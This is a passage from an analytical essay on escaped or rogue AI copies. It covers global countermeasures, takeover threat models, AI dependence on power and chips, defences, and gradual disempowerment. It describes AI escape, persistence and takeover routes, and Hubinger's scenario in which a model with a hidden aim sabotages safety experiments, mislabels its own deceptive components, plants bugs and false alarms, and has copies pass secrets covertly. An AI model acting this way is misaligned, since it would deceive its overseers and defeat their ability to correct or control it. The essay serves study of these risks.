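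Even then, the pulse might not disable the AI's chips. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse about tenfold, and large data centres often resemble such buildings. Power lines are more exposed, because long conductors pick up more energy. People could therefore lose their electricity, telephones and much of their own computing while some of the AI's chips survived. Other nuclear powers would see what looked exactly like a first strike and might retaliate. Vermeer thinks the option makes sense, if ever, only when the survival of the government or humanity is already at stake.

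Shutting down the internet would be less violent but still extremely harmful. Banks, emergency services, traffic control, armed forces and the systems that run factories and utilities all depend on it. The damage would grow with every day of the shutdown, and Segerie warned that cities would eventually starve because deliveries depend on the internet too. Vermeer considered three ways to do it:

- The companies that run the internet's main networks could stop announcing the routes by which data reaches them. Nearly the whole internet would become unreachable, but most of these companies are probably outside the United States.
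- The 12 organisations that run the internet's central address directory could switch it off. Nine of them have headquarters in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Most lookups would fail after about a day, when stored copies of the addresses expired, but an AI could keep its own list.
- Workers could physically disconnect the places where networks meet. There are over a thousand, as well as more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some important groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, though satellites and private networks would still carry some.

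None of these would delete any copies. They would make it harder for copies to spread and coordinate while people hunted for them without the internet. Escaped AIs near human level might be affected more than the opponent Vermeer imagines, because they would lose their online income and any model divided between distant buildings would stop working. A group of copies with all its chips in one room could keep running until its power or money ran out.

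The third option is to release AI tools against the rogue AI. One kind, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself from machine to machine and use up computing power that the rogue AI could otherwise use. The machines' owners would also lose the use of them, and might struggle to remove the vermin afterwards. A built-in off switch would help, but the rogue AI might find and use it.

A "hunter/killer AI" would instead track down the rogue AI and remove it. This would do less damage to everything else, but the hunter might need so much freedom to win that people could lose control of it too. Its main advantage would be computing power. With 1% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, it would have had 16 times as many chips as a rogue population with 10,000. Vermeer considers such tools more likely to work than the other options, although they are highly speculative.

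Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to offer a reliable solution once a rogue AI has spread worldwide. People would still have some means of fighting a smaller population of copies. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres or isolating parts of a network, and expects them to be an important part of an overall strategy. Where investigators can identify the machines, these measures would work at a tiny fraction of the cost of global ones.

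The extreme options would also be far out of proportion to the threat from a few hidden cells. No government would black out a continent to remove 500 chips used for fraud. Copies could persist by doing less harm than these measures would, much as people tolerate some organised crime. This strategy would be safest while the copies were few, and harder to sustain as they gathered the resources for anything more ambitious.

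Local measures work only if governments know whom they are fighting and where. Identifying who was responsible emerged as a key need in RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, in which participants playing senior American security officials had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. In the July breakout, more than a week passed before anyone knew whose agents had attacked Hugging Face. Escaped copies running on rented machines in several countries would be harder to identify, and each government might suspect a rival state before it suspected an AI with no owner. Vermeer therefore urges governments to agree on plans before a crisis, so that many countries could act quickly within their own borders.

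## Whether surviving copies could overpower humanity

A hundred hidden cells with 10,000 chips between them might survive for years without coming close to ruling anyone. To overpower humanity, they would have to make governments and armies give in or leave them unable to resist. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that, according to this year's International AI Safety Report, current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. Axios adds that AI would first have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown.

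Human-level AI would be about as good as skilled people at the tasks involved in overpowering humanity. Skilled people have tried to conquer the world, and none has succeeded, so a population of copies would need either some advantage that human conquerors lacked or people to hand it power.

### An edge in one kind of attack

Kaj Sotala argued in 2016 that an AI might not need to be better than people at most things to take over the world. According to *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, it would need some offensive ability that exceeds humanity's defence against it. A vastly superhuman AI would have such an advantage almost automatically, but so might an AI that was unremarkable in most ways and very good at one kind of attack. In Sotala's example, the AI is exceptionally good at biological warfare and moderately good at logistics and production. After society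 collapses, it builds its own infrastructure with factories it has bought legally and facilities that people have abandoned.

The AI needs a smaller advantage if attack is easier than defence. Sotala quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who writes that attackers usually benefit from a new technology before defenders do, because they adapt faster and ignore laws and bureaucracy. Defenders also have to stop every attack, since an attacker needs to succeed only once. Schneier adds that society has mostly won anyway, because criminals could not do enough damage to bring it down. He is less sure this will remain true as technology advances.

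The argument fits the uneven abilities of the AI that developers are building, because one of the skills in which it far exceeds people could be a form of attack. Extra copies might not make an AI much better at its best skill, but they could handle the ordinary logistics and production that Sotala's scenario also requires.

An AI's aims also affect how capable it would need to be to overpower humanity. An AI that cared only about calculating the digits of pi might be willing to destroy civilisation to remove a possible threat, but one that cared about the happiness of people now alive would need a gentler way to take over, which would probably require more sophisticated abilities.

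Sotala limits his argument in two ways. An AI that relies on human-run power stations gains nothing by destroying civilisation unless it can rebuild what it needs. An attack that damages the economy indiscriminately also harms the AI, as long as it shares resources with its victims. An AI therefore has less to lose by attacking if it can target its opponents more precisely.

He makes an exception for an AI that expects people to destroy it soon, which may attack even if it is unsure it could rebuild. Escaped copies that the police were about to find would be in this position, so a campaign to eliminate them could make them more reckless. An AI that expected its company to keep running it would have much better reasons to wait.

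### Electricity, chips and repairs

How much these limits protect people depends on how much AIs still need them. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that suddenly killed everyone on Earth would probably be doomed too, because people run the power stations that supply it.

Electricity grids must balance supply and demand every second, and they depend on workers to deliver fuel, operate plants and repair lines. If all these workers stopped, most grids would probably fail within days or weeks. A small population of copies could prepare for this. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example would draw about 14 megawatts, including cooling. To run them on solar power alone, the copies would need roughly 70 megawatts of panels, covering more than a square kilometre, and enough batteries to last the night. If the copies were split into 100 cells, each cell would need about a hectare and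 a half of panels, which would fit on a farm.

Chips are much harder to replace. If a tenth of them failed every year and the copies had no spares, half would be gone in less than seven years. A stockpile would delay the problem, but a growing population of copies would need new chips. A handful of factories, mostly in Taiwan, make nearly all of the most advanced chips. Those factories use machines that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, can build, and ASML buys parts from thousands of suppliers. Seizing a chip factory would therefore achieve little unless the mines, chemical plants, ports and machine-makers behind it kept working.

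AIs could escape this dependence if robots did all of that work. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposes as a milestone a population of AIs that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. Cotra thought in January 2026 that this was plausible within five to ten years. She debated the date with technology journalist Timothy B. Lee in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* She said the AIs would need factories, mines, chip plants and robots to run them, and would have to repair whatever broke. Lee thought it could take 50 years or longer because robots and self-driving cars have improved more slowly than people expected, according to PulseAugur's *AI experts clash on timeline for self-sufficient AI*.

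Even on Cotra's much shorter estimate, AIs in 2026 cannot do without people. Repairs may be the hardest work for them to take over. A robot on a production line repeats a few movements in a space designed for it, whereas a repair crew has to work out why an unfamiliar machine has stopped, often outdoors and in bad weather. Human-level AI could arrive years before robots that can do this, and until then hundreds of millions of copies might run every office in the world but still depend on people for repairs such as replacing a burnt-out transformer.

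The surviving copies could still get people to do physical work for them. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes how AIs' dependence on human workers could shrink in stages. At first, AIs direct human workers. As robots improve, people keep only the tasks at which they have a strong advantage, and eventually robots are better than the best manual workers at everything. During the first stage, workers might not need to know that they are working for AIs. An electrician who gets instructions and pay from a company may never ask who manages it. The arrangement would end if the workers found out and cared enough to stop.

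A commenter on Sotala's post pointed out that as infrastructure becomes more automated, an AI can survive more easily without people and has more systems to attack.

### How big a technological lead would be decisive

Some conquerors have won through better technology instead of greater numbers. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, used this history to argue that a single AI project could gain the ability to take over the world even if progress was gradual and its rivals were close behind. He put the chance at 30% or more.

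Kokotajlo compared countries' military strength using Elo ratings, which rank chess players. A player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score a share of

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of the points in their games, which is about 91% for a lead of 400. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910. In his view, several countries since the Industrial Revolution could have conquered the world as it was 30 years earlier. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster than it was then, a lead of between four months and three years might be worth as much as those 30 years.

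Technology companies often have leads of that length. Kokotajlo expected the leading AI project to pull further ahead, because it could use everyone else's published discoveries while keeping its own discoveries secret. He did not think spies would necessarily prevent this. The Soviet Union had agents inside the Manhattan Project but still built its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did.

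He later found a serious mistake, which he explains in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a project has 300 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival discovers 100 a year. The rival is three years behind. If research everywhere becomes ten times as fast, the rival will discover 1,000 a year, and a lead of 300 ideas will shrink to less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 such ideas.

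A project that made all its own discoveries might manage this, because its research would speed up too. But in Kokotajlo's example, 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, which its rivals can also use, so its lead in time shrinks dramatically. He concluded that this effect makes a decisive lead unlikely when many projects share in progress, which is nearly the opposite of his original claim.

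Kokotajlo still believes that a short lead would be enough if somebody could keep it. He thinks that a corporation doing 30% of the relevant research at the start of a several-year takeoff could probably do so. He imagines it taking over the US government through lobbying, activism and perhaps some skulduggery rather than war. In most of the cases he imagines, AIs that the corporation built or bought have already taken it over.

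This argument barely applies to escaped copies, even in its original form, because they would be behind the leading companies and falling further back. A commenter on the review suggested that an AI would need to control at most about half of the world's economic output to conquer humanity, since with more than half it could probably win by military force alone. Half of world output is roughly 300,000 times the $175 million annual cost of renting 10,000 chips. An AI might win with far less than half, but it would need an exceptional advantage to make up the difference. Hostile AIs would have a better chance of finding such an advantage inside the leading company than in hiding.

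### Ability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, dispute the assumption that a more capable AI will be more powerful. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* defines power as "the ability to modify one's environment" (quoted in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*). They think AI's power, not its intelligence, determines its effects.

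*Existential and/or Normal Technology* explains that people who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that greater ability leads more or less inevitably to greater power. Narayanan and Kapoor think that institutions, incentives and regulation determine how much power an AI gets, and that people can intervene in them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they describe "a long causal chain" between an increase in ability and its effects on society.

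On this view, the number of copies in Karnofsky's argument does not show how dangerous they would be. Even a hundred million highly capable copies would have very little power if they could not spend money, sign contracts or give orders to soldiers. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to be slow to hand over authority where mistakes could do serious harm. They examined about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour, such as whether a criminal will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

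AI Futures Project, a group that includes Kokotajlo, replies that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, not the most careful ones. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, even though hospitals may hesitate over official prediction software. In a survey of government employees, 51% used AI daily or several times a week. The US Defense Department had just signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. The group thinks AI companies, governments and armed forces are the adopters that matter most, and that cautious hospitals don't slow them down.

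This reply is strong if people give AIs power willingly, which Karnofsky considers the most likely course. It is much weaker for escaped copies, because nobody would knowingly put them in charge of anything. They would have to gain power through deception, theft or payment, and people could notice any of these.

The two groups disagree less about AI near human level than their papers' titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor think that auditing, monitoring and ordinary security methods can control AI even if nobody can guarantee its aims. The AI Futures Project agrees that control is an important part of a safety plan while AI is close to human level, but expects control to fail against more capable systems. It compares those systems to a determined national intelligence service, which would get past a good password that would stop an ordinary criminal.

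A large enough population of human-level copies might already resemble a spy agency. An agency can be powerful without its officers being geniuses because it has many of them, a large budget and a state that protects them. Escaped copies might match an agency's number of officers, but they would not have its budget or state protection.

### Extinction and defeat

RAND's 2025 research on extinction gives a different reason for doubt. Vermeer, who led it, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether AI could kill everyone and ignored whether it would try.

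They looked at nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible. People are numerous, adaptable and widely scattered, and a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. The team did not think nuclear weapons could kill everyone, but could not rule out engineered diseases or the deliberate release of very powerful greenhouse gases. In every scenario, an AI would need all of the following:

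- the aim of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

Current AI fails the last of these tests. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports RAND's conclusion that, in the pandemic scenario, the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died. The AI would then have no power supply, but would still have to find and kill the remaining isolated communities.

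Other RAND researchers are more worried about biological weapons. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that flawed safety assessments may create a false sense of security. If that is right, Sotala's threshold for this kind of attack may be lower than companies think. But the paper's argument concerns how easily someone could cause a catastrophe, and an AI that caused one would still have to survive it.

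The best reply to Vermeer's team is that an AI can defeat people without killing them all, or even many of them. In May 1940 the Netherlands, a country of about 9 million, surrendered within a day of a bombing raid on Rotterdam that killed roughly a thousand people. AIs trying to rule could leave human staff running the power stations. Medieval lords depended completely on peasants for food, yet the peasants seldom overthrew them, because the lords had armed men. An AI's physical dependence on people therefore protects them well against extinction but much less against domination.

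But the same examples also show what the copies would lack. The Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country and had a powerful state behind it. To rule by force, AIs would need soldiers willing to obey them, armed robots, or a threat frightening enough to work without either. Threats would be hard to make credible, since destroying the power grid, for example, would also cut off the AIs' own electricity. A more precise threat, such as shutting down one city at a time, could work better, but each demonstration would give people more reason to unite and better evidence of who was responsible.

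### Whether defences would keep up

Sotala's threshold rises whenever defences improve. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes this point in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), published on his own site. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, describes how superhuman AI might arrive within a few years and, in one ending, kill almost everyone. Buterin objects that the story's leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are.

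He estimates that better air in buildings might reduce the spread of airborne disease fourfold, immediate testing threefold, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would reduce spread 18-fold, so a disease that each patient would otherwise give to 15 people would pass to fewer than one on average, and the outbreak would die out. Sensors that detect unknown viruses in the environment would also make it harder for an attacker to spread a disease unnoticed.

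In computer security, Buterin expects defenders to win in the end, because software developers will be able to use AI to find a program's flaws before they release it. They would have to catch nearly all of them. If a critical program starts with 100 exploitable flaws and the developers have a 99% chance of catching each one, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through. If they have a 99.99% chance of catching each one, that falls to 1%. To help people resist manipulation, Buterin suggests giving them their own AIs, running on their own devices, to check what other AIs tell them.

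He doesn't claim these defences would be perfect. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a high chance of even partial failure might deter it from attacking. This argument applies well to AIs that people have trusted with important jobs, but less well to copies that expect people to destroy them anyway.

Buterin names three preconditions for a successful defence. Local authorities must run physical security, and the leading AI must not control all of them. The AI must also be unable to hack every country's defences at once. Finally, it must not control information so completely that nobody bothers to build defences.

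The strongest reply to the first precondition is that AIs would do much of the work of designing and building the defences. If the most capable AIs were secretly allied, they could delay a crucial sensor or leave a flaw in it. Buterin's case therefore depends, like the balance-of-power objection, on people having some AIs they can trust. Speed is another difficulty, because although a company can fix a program in an afternoon, installing new air filters across the world would take years, and an attacker could strike before the work is finished. Buterin seems to accept this. According to Crowdfund Insider, in September 2026 he was still optimistic about cybersecurity in the long term but saw getting through the transition as the primary problem.

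His argument works better against human-level copies than against the superintelligence he was writing about. Defenders would have AI at least as good as the attackers' and far more chips to run it on. Using 6% of the AI chips that existed in the world at the end of 2025, they could have put 100 times as much computing power into finding flaws as a rogue population with 10,000 chips.

### Sabotage inside a developer

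Hostile AIs could avoid most of these obstacles by never fighting. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, described one way to do this, sabotage, in *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems* (2024), which gives his personal views. He thinks most of the risk of a direct takeover comes from AI well above human level. But if such a system did take over, he expects that, in hindsight, things would have gone wrong earlier, around the time AIs began doing most AI safety research.

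In his main scenario, a company uses a model to run its safety experiments without knowing that training has given the model a hidden aim. To preserve that aim in later models, the model interferes with the experiments that would reveal it. When asked to label the parts of its own network, it mislabels those involved in deception. It writes tests that it will recognise if the company later uses them on it. It adds bugs that make safety methods look more successful than they are, and the company finds some of these but takes them for honest mistakes. The model also plants harmless code that looks suspicious so that the staff get used to false alarms.

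Hubinger also imagines copies that work inside the US government and leak secrets without hacking anything. One persuades an employee to share secret information, then hides it in a message to another copy that has internet access. That copy posts it where others will find it, and the information eventually reaches a rival government.

Both plans require a model to understand its situation, plan well and avoid suspicion. They also require separate copies to follow the same plan, with or without sending each other messages. Sabotage requires only the copies that the company has already assigned to the relevant experiments, rather than hundreds of millions. But the company will use several copies to check each other's work, and an honest report from one copy could expose the rest.

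Hubinger proposes a war game to test whether a model could do this. One copy would write a strategy, and other copies would have to carry it out in a simulated company without consulting the first copy or each other, unless they found a secret way to communicate. He would make the game hard enough that most unprepared human teams would fail but some well-prepared ones would succeed.

Companies already give models much of the access they would need for sabotage. Claude, for example, leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research. There is less evidence that models have the skills, since METR found weaknesses in their stealth and strategic judgement. Vaid's AI reviewer also exposed cheating by its own model, which a saboteur would have let through, but the reviewer had no hidden aim to protect.

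Even after successful sabotage, people could still switch the model off, retrain it or repeat its experiments with a different one. They would lose control later, if they relied on its false results to build a more capable successor and then trusted that successor with more power. Losing control this way therefore requires AI to keep improving, but not an intelligence explosion. If AI capabilities plateaued for a long time, the saboteur would gain very little, and researchers would have years to discover the sabotage.

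### Dependence that people cannot reverse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit et al.) argues that people might also lose control without any AI plotting against them. For example, a government that got its revenue from automated companies and its security from automated forces would no longer need taxpayers or soldiers, and could ignore its citizens at much less risk.

Changes in one part of society would make it harder to resist changes in another. Companies that had grown rich by replacing workers with AI could use the money to influence politics, and AI-written news and entertainment could persuade people that nothing was wrong. Anyone who refused to use AI would lose out to competitors who used it. A commenter on Sotala's post had raised a similar possibility, that AIs might come to dominate the economy simply by becoming better than people at more and more jobs.

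People would still own the AIs, however, and could vote to change course. Pensioners do little paid work, and few would say that they have lost control of society. The evidence from countries that depend on oil revenue is mixed. Many of their governments need little from their citizens and give them little attention, but Norway was a well-established democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may survive losing their economic foundation if they are in place beforehand.

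AIs that served their owners faithfully could warn them about the danger, but the overall result could still be bad even if each owner got good advice. For example, if a company will go bankrupt unless it replaces its staff, an honest AI will tell it to replace them.

Copying matters more for taking over most work than for sabotage, because AI must be cheap and plentiful to do that much work. The world's AI chips cannot yet run nearly enough AI workers for that. Most objections to Karnofsky's argument don't apply to this route, because the copies would not need to plot together.

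Gradual dependence on AIs could make control infeasible in the same sense as persistence, because people would be unable to shut the AIs down without more disruption than they would accept, even though everyone knew where the machines were. This would not amount to overpowering humanity, since the AIs might have no aims to impose on anyone. In the early years, a country could reverse course by paying more for human labour. After AIs had run its power grid and hospitals for 20 years, most of the people who knew how to do those jobs would have retired, and training enough replacements would take years. A country that tried to go back alone would be weaker than its rivals in the meantime, so even a government that wanted to go back might wait for others to go first.
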